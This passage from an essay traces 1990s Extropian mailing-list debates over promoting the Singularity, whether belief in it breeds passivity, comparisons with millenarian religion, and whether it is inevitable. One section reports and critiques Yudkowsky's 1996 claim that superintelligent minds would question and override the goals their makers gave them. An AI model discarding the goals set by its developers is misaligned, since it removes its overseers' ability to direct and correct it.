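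He also said that even if he believed in Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity, he might not want to spread it like this. He hoped to survive the event, and his survival might depend on the beliefs of the people who triggered it. He expected everyone to die if Nazi scientists triggered it, and thought paranoid survivalists would also kill everyone or, at best, keep them under tight control. "Nice" people might spare him, or even help him become something greater.

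Sullivan didn't show that the makers' attitudes would carry over into what they made, so anyone who expects a superhuman mind to discard its makers' opinions has no reason to accept his argument. If those attitudes do carry over, a campaign built on threat and haste is dangerous even when every statement in it is true, because it will tend to recruit people drawn to threat and haste.

### Watson's edits and where Yudkowsky stopped

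Watson, a technical writer who had run for office several times, gave Yudkowsky the detailed criticism he had asked for. She told him to replace "subjective years" with something measurable, and pointed out that he had called self-improving intelligence an easy argument at point 2 and a hard one at points 11 and 12. If he had to mention doom, she advised him to describe three groups of people and put the pessimists second, where readers would remember them least. She wanted him to say that nanotechnology would transform the economy rather than replace it, and to leave out gray goo. On copying minds into computers, she said that even she, an Extropian who hoped to live forever, liked having a body.

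She objected mainly to the ending of history, which she thought would repel almost everyone. She also worried that as the idea passed from person to person, the Singularity and nanotechnology would drop out, leaving only the catchphrase that history was about to end, and that some "nut" might take this as a reason to wipe out humanity. This was a serious objection to the design, because Yudkowsky had designed the last point for people to pass on.

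Yudkowsky was delighted that somebody was "thinking in terms of psychology instead of elaborate debates". He agreed to replace talk of the end of history with talk of new beginnings, though he worried about sounding New Age, and he agreed that the letter shouldn't mention taking anything away from people. He told Watson that he didn't think she would really have a choice about giving up the body, since by then everyone would be so clever that the right answer would be obvious. He would try to tell the public that anyone who still wanted a physical body after becoming superintelligent would undoubtedly be allowed to keep it. This is consistent with what he told Watson, but it leaves out his expectation that nobody would want to.

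He refused only one of these suggestions, Watson's point that people want to be at the helm. He couldn't think of a way to tell them they would be "without just plain lying". He proposed instead to write that "WE will have powers beyond OUR imagination" and let readers take comfort from the pronouns. This wording avoided a false statement but left a more reassuring impression than his own beliefs supported.

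When a critic said that memetic engineering sounded like sales, Yudkowsky agreed that it nearly was. The difference, he said, was that a meme is its own advertisement, so the designer works on "not just presentation but also content". This makes the conflict with accuracy worse, because a salesman usually has to sell the product as it is, whereas someone designing an idea to spread can change the idea. Unless truth is a separate requirement, nothing prevents those changes from making the idea less accurate.

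Yudkowsky did set one such limit. When the critic suggested studying the ideas that Hitler spread, Yudkowsky answered that he would not build self-righteousness into the Singularity meme, even if the meme died without it. But he said that if he decided the meme would become self-righteous anyway, he might add a little self-righteousness himself, to give it vitality and to keep out worse kinds.

The thread soon drifted from its purpose, and by 2 December Yudkowsky was using it to discuss evolution and the enhancement of human intelligence. Elsewhere on the list, he was defending himself against a charge of "Singularity-worship". In January 1997, in a message that Yudkowsky answered, Dan Fabulich asked whether an idea that can never be a dogma could spread better than authoritarian ones. Morrow, in *Hextropianism*, instead feared that a mutant version of the Extropian creed would spread very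 well and ruin the lives of those who caught it. He recommended humour as an inoculation.

### The advice in the Plan

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in the Plan's chapter on "memetics strategy". By then he had given up trying to reach most of the human race at once. He now wanted founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers", whom he expected to find through outlets such as the technology site Slashdot and the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. He guessed that at least a thousand people had to actually read an article to produce one useful helper, or about a tenth as many if the readers were already used to such ideas. He planned to turn to Silicon Valley next. He thought that the project should perhaps avoid becoming a public issue if it could succeed without becoming one, but he doubted that the idea would stay out of public view for that long.

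The new choice of audience largely meets Sullivan's first objection, since it favours readers who will check the argument. But it raises an ethical question that the form letter didn't, because Yudkowsky, who had once wanted to tell everyone that their world was ending, was now prepared to end it without telling most of them. He called the question "somewhat moot", because somebody else would spread the news anyway.

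He also abandoned cold approaches like the letter to Andreessen. The well-known people he needed had learned to ignore strangers, so they would have to read an article and contact him first.

Yudkowsky ranked people by "shock level", the most advanced technology they were comfortable with, to decide how much to tell each audience. He advised writers not to take readers up more than two levels at a time. An article for people near the bottom of the scale could discuss nanotechnology and AI, but should leave out godlike machines and the runaway feedback that had opened the form letter. To startle readers quickly, he recommended asking what happens to the doubling of computer speed once AIs are doing the research. This question restated the form letter's first point without giving a year.

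The Plan is also clearer about dates, because it separates the target from the forecast. Yudkowsky aimed to finish an AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, and warned that this was "not the most likely date". He guessed that, at the current rate of progress, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020. He feared that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world, so he wanted to finish AI first. In 1996 he had used one number both to predict and to motivate. With separate dates, he could urge people to hurry without misstating when he expected success, although the urgency now depended on his guess about nanotechnology.

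His rule for honest simplification was "invariance under the whole story". A short article can leave things out, but a reader who goes on to the detailed web pages should never feel that the article was a lie. Writers must not assert anything they disbelieve or appeal to an emotion they wouldn't act on themselves. They may let readers warm to the Singularity before explaining its dangers, as long as they don't use that warmth to persuade readers that there are no dangers. The form letter's title would probably have failed this test, because a reader drawn in by the date 2025 would have reached a web page whose author thought the Singularity might be less than five years away.

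The rule is weaker than it looks, because the writer decides which features of the story have to stay the same. Yudkowsky thought that a small group of enhanced people working for the common good had the same moral structure as a superhuman machine rebuilding the Solar System molecule by molecule, and that the two differed only in scale. He wouldn't describe the first if he believed in the second, but he advised staying vague so that readers would imagine whatever they could accept. Many people would welcome the first and be horrified by the second, so scale matters most to them.

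In January 2000, *Memetics* (Yudkowsky, 2000) condensed the chapter into ten commandments in mock-biblical English. In the ninth, Yudkowsky tells writers to leave "endless caveats" out of a short article and put them on the web pages it refers to. In the tenth, he requires that whatever they say be true. This may work for recruits, who are curious enough to follow the links. Yudkowsky knew many other readers would stop at the article, and that journalists and friends would repeat only its most exciting lines. Many people would therefore get the catchphrase without the caveats, as Watson had feared in 1996.

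## Does believing in the Singularity make people passive?

When Yudkowsky looked for recruits, he assumed that people who came to expect the Singularity would want to work on it. On 2 December 1996, two days after he asked for help with his form letter, several subscribers told him that the belief was likely to have the opposite effect, because anyone who thinks a superhuman mind will soon solve every problem has an excuse not to work on those problems.

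### The objection and who made it

The quarrel started with a remark about cryonics. Subscribers were discussing what it would cost to revive frozen patients, and Yudkowsky answered "Zero". He wrote that any technology that could revive a person could grow a new body as easily as repair the old one, and that revival would in any case happen after the Singularity, when costs would be "effectively zero".

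Sandberg replied with what he called his bi-monthly reaction, "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" He complained that many Extropians saw the Singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself". He thought it was a neat idea of Vinge's that fitted some trends, but he saw no more support for it than for the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat. If anyone had better support, he wanted to see a well-researched paper. He compared the hope that nanotechnology or AI would solve everything to old pulp stories in which a lone inventor builds the first spaceship in his backyard, when real spaceships took thousands of engineers, scientists and workers. Like Szabo, he separated what an analyst can estimate from pure speculation. He could say that repairing frozen cells would take mature nanotechnology and a good understanding of medicine, but for the Singularity he could only write "requires...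 what?"

Eric Watt Forste (1996) agreed in *Singularity-worship*, whose title became the argument's name for the rest of the month. He was distressed that talk of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" and of how to spread memes had taken over the list. He offered free software as an example of real work and asked how many subscribers were contributing to projects such as Linux.

Sandberg complained about evidence and didn't say that believers stop working, but James Rogers did a few hours later. Rogers, who was writing a free database system for Linux, called the Singularity "kind of an easy way out", an excuse to do nothing because "the Singularity will do it". He recommended acting as though it will never happen, "if only to get things done". This is a sensible rule for someone writing a database, which will be useful for years either way, but it is poor advice for anyone who might affect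 how the first superhuman machine turns out, because they wouldn't prepare for the future that matters most.

Max More most likely wrote the best-known sentence of the dispute, that the Singularity has "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". In August 1997 Yudkowsky credited it to Sandberg, adding "I believe", but he had probably misremembered, because the sentence is not in Sandberg's message. Yudkowsky had first answered it on the evening of 2 December, addressing "my good Lyle and More". Earlier that day, Hal Finney had agreed with "Max's general point" and wondered whether the Extropian Principles needed something about critical thinking. More or Lyle also wrote "There is no heaven, there will be no Singularity", and went on to say that a wonderful posthuman future would take critical thinking, creativity and hard work.

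Put together from these messages, the passivity objection runs:

1. Believers regard the Singularity as inevitable, easy and destined.
2. People who expect rescue, whatever they themselves do, stop working on the things that matter.
3. So the idea makes people passive.

Believing that the Singularity is inevitable would not by itself make someone passive. A believer would still have reason to act if he thought it was certain but might be terrible, or that it would be wonderful but needed fifty years of work. To be complacent, he has to think it is certain, good, close, and unaffected by anything he does. Sandberg's three adjectives nearly cover these conditions, which is why his complaint about evidence turned so easily into a complaint about idleness. Cultishness needs a separate argument, since a cult can keep its members very busy.

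### Yudkowsky's two kinds of problem

"Don't accuse *me* of lying idle," Yudkowsky wrote. He pointed to his web page *Algernon's Law*, a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology, and asked his critics what they had done.

He also argued that people must solve some problems before the Singularity but can leave others until afterwards. He named the nature of consciousness, the amplification of intelligence, nanotechnology and AI as problems to solve first. The questions that could wait included whether the Singularity is a good thing, whether the "Powers" (superhuman minds, a term from a Vinge novel) will be ethical, and whether anyone can revive the frozen. People needed answers to these only where they affected what to do now, and he thought "Almost certainly", "of course" and "consider the alternative" were enough for that. Superhuman minds would deal with the rest in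 seconds, so people should build them as soon as possible. He asked, "how do we get from there to inactivity?"

Yudkowsky accepted that the Singularity would come and would be good, but not that it would come without work. Logically, he was right, because if a machine will solve everything, but only once somebody has built it, a believer has an unusually strong reason to help build it.

Yudkowsky had shown that the belief need not make a programmer passive, but his reply applies to only a few kinds of work. He told the list that there was no use in discussing "anything at all" that happens in a world with transhumans, and that he hated any meme about events later than 2010, although his title for the form letter two days earlier had put the end of history in 2025. Few people can contribute to AI or nanotechnology. A nurse or a historian who accepted his argument would conclude that other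 people's work was now more important than ever, but would find no reason in it to continue their own.

The argument also depends on correctly judging which problems can wait. If the ethics of a superhuman mind depend on how people design it, they have to solve that problem before they build it. In 1996 Yudkowsky, the most energetic person in the thread, was passive about this problem because he thought it could wait. He changed his mind a few years later and made it his main work for much of his career.

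### McCluskey's motive and Sandberg's guess

Peter McCluskey, who had helped write the Extropian FAQ, found the objection strange because the idea of the Singularity had affected him in the opposite way. On 5 December he called it one of the most powerful motivators possible. He argued that the more suddenly electronic intelligence comes to dominate the world, the easier it is to imagine one person making the difference between a future of friendly beings and one of hostile beings. If the change is gradual, millions of people each contribute a little and nobody's share matters much.

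Yudkowsky assumed that the outcome would be good, whereas McCluskey was motivated by the chance that it might not be. McCluskey's view answers the passivity objection more completely, because people who hold it don't expect to be rescued.

Sandberg allowed that McCluskey might be motivated, but guessed that "95% of all people" would become passive. Personal responsibility is hard, he wrote, and people who hear that individuals can change the entire future get very scared that they or somebody else might make a mess of it. He thought most would ask their politicians to make sure it never happened.

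Asking politicians for a ban is a kind of action, though not one Sandberg wanted. More importantly, he attributed passivity to fear of being responsible for the future, whereas Rogers had attributed it to a belief that the future is safe. Telling people that everything depends on them should rouse those who are complacent, but on Sandberg's account it would paralyse nearly everybody else. If both effects are real, anyone who wants to present the Singularity without making people passive has to know which kind of listener they are talking to.

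### Cryonics as a test

McCluskey then gave the first evidence for the objection from his own case. He admitted that the idea made him more complacent in a few areas, such as cryonics research, though he added that these would not have been his top priorities anyway. Eugene Leitl replied within hours, "See? The harm's done, already." Leitl argued that the Singularity was not certain, because growth that looks explosive can flatten out and delay it indefinitely, and that McCluskey might find himself on his deathbed with no decent method of preserving him. He said that so few scientists worked on the problem that even one more competent person would make a large difference, whereas the world already had plenty of computer professionals. He urged readers to devote their lives to cryobiology even if it never made them rich. In a postscript, he said that he was not doing cryonics research himself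 and had not signed up to be frozen.

The postscript weakens Leitl's case more than he may have noticed. He doubted the Singularity and thought the research vital, but he wasn't doing it. So people can neglect cryonics without expecting a superhuman mind to rescue them, as almost everyone in the world did.

Paul Wakfer, who was doing and promoting such research, was delighted to hear somebody else say these things. He had long thought that Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, which popularised nanotechnology, was a mixed blessing for cryonics at best. Readers could conclude that nobody needed to learn how to freeze people with less damage, because future machines would repair it. He now thought the same of the Singularity, and suspected that the overall effect was negative. He reminded the list that nobody had proof that a person frozen by current methods would come back with their mind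 intact. Researchers had not tried most of the plausible combinations of protective chemicals, so he thought the solution might even turn out to be easy. He would have enjoyed nanotechnology more, but had chosen cryonics because so few people were working on it. He called it "*insane*" for people who wanted to see the future to do virtually nothing for cryonics. He was also asking them for money, and when E. Shaun Russell praised suspended animation, Wakfer suggested that he back up his words with a pledge to the Prometheus Project, Wakfer's research scheme.

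McCluskey thought he was being sensible rather than passive. He asked whether it might be better to give cryonics $2,000 in five years than $1,000 now, if he could double his money in that time by investing in semiconductor companies. He also thought that if he was healthy enough to live until people could copy their minds into computers, he might do better to keep his money and see what investments appeared. Wakfer replied that being frozen was insurance against the ultimate catastrophe, and that nobody should weigh it against their chance of needing it. He also thought that copying a mind was many decades away and would probably involve destroying a frozen brain to scan it, so McCluskey would need good freezing in any case.

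Another subscriber, Lee Daniel Crocker, called Wakfer's point about insurance "mystical nonsense". Crocker paid for his own cryonics arrangements, but he had decided to do so by comparing the cost with the odds and the benefit. He had rejected smart drugs and the calorie-restricted diet that Wakfer followed by the same method. He thought that somebody else could rationally accept the risk of dying in the next ten years and keep the money. McCluskey argued similarly on 13 December that although Wakfer could imagine circumstances in which waiting turned out to be a mistake, anyone could do the same for Wakfer's strategy.

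McCluskey's figures imply a return of almost 15 percent a year. If a dollar of research does equal good whenever he spends it, and he only wants to save himself, waiting beats giving now unless he is more likely than not to die within five years. A healthy adult's risk is far lower than that. Early research may be worth more, however, because later researchers can build on it, and in a field as unexplored as Wakfer described, it could easily be worth more than twice as much. The argument for waiting will also look just as good in five years if the shares are still doubling, and a person who keeps following it gives nothing until he falls ill, when new research will come too late for him. To avoid this, McCluskey needed to decide in advance what would make him stop waiting, but the messages contain no such condition.

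By his own account, one man's belief in the Singularity did reduce his interest in cryonics, but he then put his effort into other things. Whether that is regrettable depends on what he did with the money and how promising cryonics was.

### The professor and the chickens

The second thread began with a concession by Yudkowsky (1997). In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, he told the list on 21 August that a professor he knew, who was working on more efficient chickens, had read *Staring into the Singularity*, liked it, and said, "Perhaps I'll retire, since everything I do is going to be obsoleted anyway." Yudkowsky asked him whether this work wasn't useful right now, and whether feeding more people wouldn't help bring about the Singularity. The professor agreed that the work was useful and said he supposed he wouldn't retire.

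Yudkowsky had found it "truly fantastic" that anyone could read about the Singularity and then sit and wait for it, and he could express his feelings only by typing several rows of question marks. He said that he couldn't explain what had happened, but that Sandberg seemed to be right and the idea "CAN lead to passivity". He asked how to present it so that this would not happen again.

Yudkowsky had no reason to invent a story that lost him the argument. The story shows that an intelligent reader who admired the essay could draw the passive conclusion unprompted, which Yudkowsky had thought almost impossible. But the professor may have been half joking, and he gave up the idea after a single question. Nothing in the story indicates that any work involving chickens was delayed.

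His mistake was to treat work that will become obsolete as work that is not worth doing. Even if a Singularity were certain to arrive in 2025, a better chicken that reached farms in 2000 would feed people for 25 years first. If he thought the chance of a Singularity by then was one half, a project that would bring benefits only after 2025 would lose about half of its expected value. That would be a reason to choose quicker projects, and it might persuade someone close to retirement to stop working, but it would not make everything he did pointless. Passivity is justified only if the date is both near and nearly certain, and Yudkowsky's essay encouraged readers to believe that it was.

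Russell, a poet and musician who edited a transhumanist arts section, answered the next day that "it takes people to make it happen". He added that if everyone sat back and worshipped the Singularity, it would not happen, and it might as well be a deity whom believers expect to bring salvation on a certain date. He advised Yudkowsky to begin by explaining how people could create it. This would correct a reader who thought the Singularity would happen whatever people did. It is a weaker answer to the professor, who could reasonably think that other people would build the machine whether or not he went on breeding chickens. Russell's argument gives no particular person a reason to continue, because one person's stopping would not prevent the Singularity.

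### Passive and dynamic optimism

Sandberg joined the thread a week later. He thought the answer depended on the kind of optimist a person was. A passive optimist thinks, "Things will get better, so I can as well relax", while a dynamic optimist thinks, "We can make things better". Extropians knew the term because Dynamic Optimism was one of their five principles. The introduction to *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010) lists a 1992 essay by More with that title.

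The two optimists may expect an equally good future but differ over whether their own efforts affect it, so whether someone is passive is a separate question from how hopeful they are. This is also true of pessimists, whom Sandberg didn't mention. Moravec expected machines to leave people behind and said that it didn't matter what people did, a passive view but not an especially cheerful one. McCluskey feared hostile machines and was eager to get to work.

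Sandberg proposed telling people that they could determine what kind of singularity they would get. He gave four examples. A small elite might use nanotechnology to transcend and leave everyone else behind. Everyone might merge into one mind, which he named after the Borg of *Star Trek* and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin. New kinds of beings might proliferate, as they did in the Cambrian period. Or people might ignore what was happening and make no attempt to control it. "Individual choices will make these more or less likely," he wrote.

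This was a better answer than Russell's because it gives people something to do even if they think some singularity will come regardless. Yet eight months earlier Sandberg had guessed that 95 percent of people would be too frightened to act if they heard that individuals could change the entire future. Perhaps he thought people would find it less frightening to make an outcome slightly more likely than to decide it alone. That would be a reasonable middle course, though it gives up much of what had inspired McCluskey, who liked the idea because one person might make so large a difference.

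### How good the evidence was

All of this evidence is anecdotal. One man was complacent about a cause he already ranked low, and another talked about retiring but changed his mind. Sandberg called his 95 percent figure a guess. Nobody compared what believers achieved with the achievements of similar people who had never heard of the Singularity, so nobody can say how much work the idea prevented, or whether it prevented more than it inspired.

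Even a comparison might mislead, because a person who wants to avoid a difficult project may use the Singularity as an excuse, as Rogers suspected, and would have found another excuse without it. Likewise, Yudkowsky, who helped to found an institute in 2000, might have thrown himself into something else if he had never read Vinge. His career does prove that a person can believe in the Singularity and work hard. The sentence about "cultishness, and passivity" claims only that the idea *can* lead to them, and the professor's example is nearly enough to support the part about passivity. But that claim is very weak, since almost any hopeful belief can do the same. Sandberg's guess about 95 percent of people went much further, but neither McCluskey nor the professor had been frightened into idleness. Later, More called people who wait "passive singularitarians", but nobody counted them.

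### "Cultishness"

Journalists had called the Extropians a cult well before December 1996. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to be immortal and to privatise the oceans. Aegis (1997), in *Extropian cult listing*, remembered finding them in the index of a guide for Generation X as something like "a fringe cult", and also imagined the frozen head of More, their founder, in a shrine two thousand years after his death. These writers were reacting to the Extropians' combination of immortality, space travel and libertarian politics, so their descriptions don't show that belief in the Singularity was the reason for the cult label.

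If "cultish" describes how people hold a belief, the thread itself is some evidence against the charge. Hanson (1996), in *Go "Old Farts" Go!*, was pleased by how sceptical the list had become. When someone posted an enthusiastic but not very rigorous analysis of some future change, others would point out the holes. He wished he could show the past month's messages to people who thought of Extropians as loopy Californian airheads. Ken Kittlitz, another subscriber, responded to Finney's call for more critical thinking by recommending a textbook on the subject, which he said sounded like "a Singularity survival guide".

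Yudkowsky's message of 2 December is the best evidence on the other side. He said that he had "looked into the Beyond" and told his critics that every argument they could muster was "derived from your merely human mind", and that if he said they were wrong, they were almost certainly wrong. This argument protects a belief from every objection, but it would also discredit the belief itself, since Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a Singularity came from a human mind too. He twice admitted that he might be wrong, and said he could understand why his view looked like "religious ecstasy" to the others.

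Damien Sullivan had asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure. Sullivan suspected that human minds might already be general enough to understand, given time, anything a greater mind could invent. Superhuman minds would then be much cleverer than people but not incomprehensible. Yudkowsky replied the next day, conceding that his statements had sounded like pure faith. He wrote that the others could not have known that he had based "The Powers will be ethical" on long thought about how minds handle goals.

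In Yudkowsky's summary of the argument, a mind pursues most of its goals for the sake of further goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, for example, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. A sufficiently intelligent mind will question the justification of every goal it has, including those its makers gave it. If some goal justifies itself, and so is the real meaning of life, such a mind will look for it and may adopt it in place of the built-in ones. If human lives have objective value, the Powers will know. If they don't, Yudkowsky wrote, then ethically speaking he didn't care whether "we get ground up for spare atoms", and he asked whether this was now "sufficiently atheist".

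Sullivan answered the remark about spare atoms with "I care." He remained "highly unconvinced", pointing out that Yudkowsky did not know what the meaning of life was and yet assumed that a Power that found it would be ethical. The argument works only if a self-justifying goal exists, a superhuman mind can find it, and the mind's design lets the discovery override its existing goals. Yudkowsky gave a reason only for thinking that the mind would look. Later in the month Hara Ra remarked that if he put "God" in place of "Powers", the thread became theology. It does read that way, because Yudkowsky was trying to infer the good will of an unimaginably greater being from its intelligence alone. But he offered premises, and Sullivan could say which of them he rejected.

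By 2001 Yudkowsky sounded quite different. On 15 January 2001 the British science-fiction writer Charlie Stross asked the list why people associated Extropianism with such unmitigated optimism that some circles saw it as a joke. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could accuse him of being purely optimistic, since he took pride in being the first to point out "an ominous cloud of doom", or of encouraging a "lay-back-and-wait-for-the-Singularity attitude". He blamed the word "cult" on reporters who knew only that Extropians liked technology and that Max More lived in California. He was willing to accept "ideology", but said that using "cult" was like calling the main professional society for computer scientists a nationwide conspiracy.

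He didn't define "cult", so this is more a complaint about lazy reporters than an argument. But his position on passivity had improved since 1996. Instead of "of course", he now claimed only "a significant chance" that humanity would come through all right, and someone who believes that has much less excuse to wait.

### The Rapture, and what believers do before the end

Forste's joke referred to the expectation, common among American evangelicals, that Christ will suddenly take believers up to heaven and give them new bodies while everyone else faces years of disaster. Russell had made a similar comparison the same day, writing that doomsayers always announce that something "is near" and that either "end" or "singularity" can fill the blank.

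In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, the sociologist James Hughes (2012), who had helped to run the World Transhumanist Association, called the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect" of the transhumanist movement. He used "Singularitarian" for anyone who expects the Singularity, including Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whereas Yudkowsky reserved it for people who work to bring it about. Hughes thought most Singularitarians expected that they and other well-connected technical people would be among the lucky ones who merge with superhuman minds. By his account, some were sure that those minds would treat ordinary humans with godlike compassion, while others were less hopeful about anyone left behind. He found the harshest view in Moravec, who wrote that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten".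 Hughes belonged to a rival wing of transhumanism, and he cited no survey to support his claim about what most Singularitarians expected.

Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, reported a 2005 survey of transhumanists in general, in which 93 percent expected human progress to come from human accomplishment and not from "divine intervention, grace, or redemption". They weren't waiting for God, but the survey can't show whether they were waiting for a machine, because a person who expects an AI to solve everything can call the AI a human accomplishment and answer yes.

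If the Singularity is a millenarian belief, the history of such beliefs should help show whether they make people idle. Many of the earlier movements in Hughes's history were extremely active. The Mormons migrated west to build a new Zion. The members of the Oneida community, who thought the millennium had already begun, gave up marriage and private property and tried to breed more perfect children. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*, which envisioned a transfigured socialist humanity, inspired hundreds of clubs and a political party. Hughes worried about violent confrontation, which he thought was becoming more likely because every side was convinced that the fate of humanity was at stake. But historians tend to notice movements that built or destroyed something, and can more easily miss people who waited quietly at home.

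Christian theology makes a distinction similar to Sandberg's. Premillennialists expect Christ to return first and then establish a thousand years of peace, so they believe human effort cannot bring that peace about. Postmillennialists, who included many nineteenth-century American reformers, expect people to build the better world and Christ to return at the end of it. Yudkowsky is closer to the postmillennialists because he thought nothing would happen until somebody built a superhuman mind, while the believers Rogers complained about are closer to the premillennialists.

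People who cannot hasten the end may still find plenty to do before it. The pastor Rick Warren told the millions of readers of *The Purpose Driven Life* that speculating about the date of Christ's return was futile and that they should focus on the mission Christ had given them. The Millerites, an American movement, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Some Millerite farmers left their crops in the fields that autumn because they believed nobody would need them, but the movement had also spent years printing newspapers and holding camp meetings to warn everyone else.

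This suggests that waiting and zeal can go together. A person who expects the world to change completely on a near date may drop ordinary work and devote himself to whatever seems to matter before then. Yudkowsky's division of problems into two kinds has this effect, as does McCluskey's decision to leave cryonics for later. On this reading, More and Yudkowsky each described one of the belief's two effects, and how much good or harm follows depends on whether the believer has chosen the right work to keep.

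### Resemblance and truth

According to Hughes, most Singularitarians angrily rejected the comparison with religion. He quoted a list of differences from Wikipedia, which he presumed one of them had written. The differences included that the Singularity was a natural event that humans would cause, that its nature depended on what they did, that its outcome was uncertain, that it brought no privilege for insiders or revenge on unbelievers, and that the case for it rested on evidence. Several of these beliefs would remove the grounds for passivity, but in 1996 some believers did not hold them. Yudkowsky had taken the good will of the Powers for granted, and Sandberg complained that people treated the event as destiny.

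The believers' better reply is that a resemblance to religion does not make a prediction false. People have always wanted to escape death and toil, so a technology that offered either would sound like heaven even if there were excellent evidence that it would work. Yudkowsky insisted that he derived his views from his experience of greater and lesser minds "and not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". In *SI*, Yudkowsky (1996) also turned the comparison on a subscriber who imagined a machine with an IQ of 1,600 losing patience with humanity and starting Armageddon. He quoted a description of heaven as a city 15,000 miles square, with walls compared to the Great Wall of China. He thought both writers had taken something familiar and made it bigger.

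Still, the resemblance is a reason for care. If people in many centuries have found it easy to believe in a sudden and imminent transformation, and have so far been wrong about the date, then feeling convinced by the Singularity is very weak evidence for it. A believer needs evidence that would persuade someone who had no wish for it to be true, which is what Sandberg asked for in 1996. By January 1999 he was as worried about fear as about hope. He complained that the Singularity had become "a meme gone bad", an all-powerful group mind lurking somewhere beyond 2020, and he still wanted analysis that gave way neither to wishful thinking nor to "here be monsters".

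## Inevitable, or dependent on what people do?

On 7 April 1999, Lyle Burkhead asked the Extropian list whether the Singularity was going to happen "regardless of what any particular person does or does not do", or whether it was contingent. Two days earlier, in *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) had invited people to join a new mailing list for Singularitarians, and Burkhead was replying in that thread. He was probably the "Lyle" whom Yudkowsky had answered during the 1996 quarrel over passivity.

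Jason Spencer, another subscriber, wondered why Burkhead had asked, and whether he suspected that Extropians were "so numbed by our own memes" that they took the Singularity for granted. Burkhead said that "the problem of motivation" bothered him. If the Singularity was going to happen anyway, he saw no reason to spend his time and money trying to make it happen, and thought he would do better to work on things that depended on him.

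### Burkhead's argument

James Rogers had complained in 1996 that believers used the Singularity as an excuse. Burkhead's point doesn't depend on anybody's psychology, because he was asking what a perfectly diligent person ought to do. His reasoning runs:

1. The Singularity will happen whatever any particular person does.
2. Working on something makes sense only if the work could change whether it happens.
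3. So no particular person has a reason to work on the Singularity.

The first premise is easy to confuse with the claim that the Singularity is certain. An event can be certain because so many people are determined to bring it about, even though it would not happen if they all did nothing. Philosophers have called this confusion the idle argument since antiquity. In their example, a sick man decides not to call the doctor because he is fated to recover, although calling the doctor may be how he is fated to recover. Burkhead avoided the confusion by writing "any particular person", since one programmer among thousands may well make no difference to whether a superhuman machine ever exists.

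People can have reason to act even when an outcome is inevitable. Everyone is certain to die, and people still wear seat belts, because they care when and how they die. Dan Clemmensen made a similar point in his reply to Burkhead on 9 April, writing that the Singularity was inevitable "but its timing is not". He thought people should hurry it along because it would do little for anyone who died before it arrived, possibly including Burkhead, and because it was probably in a race with some catastrophe such as a war, a plague or a comet. He doubted that people could also influence its course, but if they could, he thought doing so would be "the last and most important job for humanity".

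His second reason contradicts his opening words. If a comet might hit Earth first, the Singularity is not inevitable, and hurrying could determine whether it happens at all.

### Whether, when and what kind

A person's work could change whether a Singularity happens, when it happens, or what kind it is, and someone who thinks one of these is fixed may still have a reason to work on the others. Vinge raised two of these questions in the abstract of his 1993 essay, asking whether progress toward it was avoidable and, if not, whether people could guide events so as to survive.

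Yudkowsky answered Burkhead's question with "Absolutely contingent." If self-copying machines consumed the planet, there would be no Singularity. But he saw "no realistic stable states" other than a Singularity and the destruction of the world. He thought that a Singularity would eventually occur if anyone survived, and that without one somebody would eventually destroy the world.

Some invented numbers make his position clearer. Suppose that in each year there is a 2 percent chance of a Singularity and a 1 percent chance that humanity destroys itself. Sooner or later one or the other is bound to happen, and the Singularity comes first two times in three:

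chance of a Singularity = 2 / (2 + 1) = 67 percent.

If people work hard enough to double the Singularity's yearly chance to 4 percent, it comes first four times in five, and the average wait for one outcome or the other falls from 33 years to 20. In this model, bringing the Singularity forward also makes it more likely to happen, which is why Yudkowsky could call it contingent and still care so much about speed.

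The model assumes that the yearly chances of the two events never shrink. If their combined chance starts at 3 percent and shrinks by a twentieth each year, there is about a 55 percent chance that neither event ever happens. So Yudkowsky needed to show that no civilisation could avoid both indefinitely. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, first issued in January 2000 and revised in 2001, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that over a thousand years somebody was sure to build an AI or improve a human brain, whatever safeguards were in place, and that even evolution would produce a superintelligence within a million years. He added that if a species could carry on indefinitely with minds like ours, some earlier one would already have filled the universe, including Earth. He concluded that people could choose only whether a superweapon or a superintelligence came first.

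These reasons cast doubt on a permanent pause, but they don't rule out one that lasts for centuries, which is as far ahead as anyone alive in 2000 had reason to plan. In the discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, the novelist David Brin included a third outcome, a retreat into a more traditional society that discouraged dangerous exploration. Vinge thought a world like that would have its ups and downs, including the fall of civilisations. Such a world isn't quite stable, but it is neither a Singularity nor the end of humanity.

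Yudkowsky had sounded more fatalistic in his comment for that discussion. He wrote that the Singularity "happens to everyone and it will happen to us", and answered "No" to whether anyone could avoid it, although he allowed that some species die first. His belief hardly changed between 1998 and 1999, but "inevitable" had become "contingent". Vinge said he felt great sympathy with the comment, and noted that it paired the claim that the Singularity was good with the claim that it was nearly certain. He pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies had used this pairing, whether or not their claims were true, and added that sometimes it *is* true.

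By 2000 Yudkowsky was warning other Singularitarians not to describe the Singularity as fated. He wrote that if something will happen regardless of what people do, "that's destiny", whereas the Singularity was a natural event that would happen because people made it happen. Elsewhere he wrote that one nuclear war could delay it by hundreds of years, and he quoted another subscriber, Michael Butler, as saying that people shouldn't stand at the bus stop if they "turn out to be the bus driver".

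Butler's joke is a good reply to people who assume that somebody else is doing the work. It doesn't show that any given person is the driver, since most people on a bus aren't. The joke is more persuasive when fewer people are doing the work, which is why Leitl borrowed it in September 1999 for research on preserving brains. He said nobody in the civilised world was doing that research, so anyone waiting for it would probably wait for ever. The joke suited a neglected field much better than computer hardware, which a great many companies were already developing.

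### Contingent, but on what?

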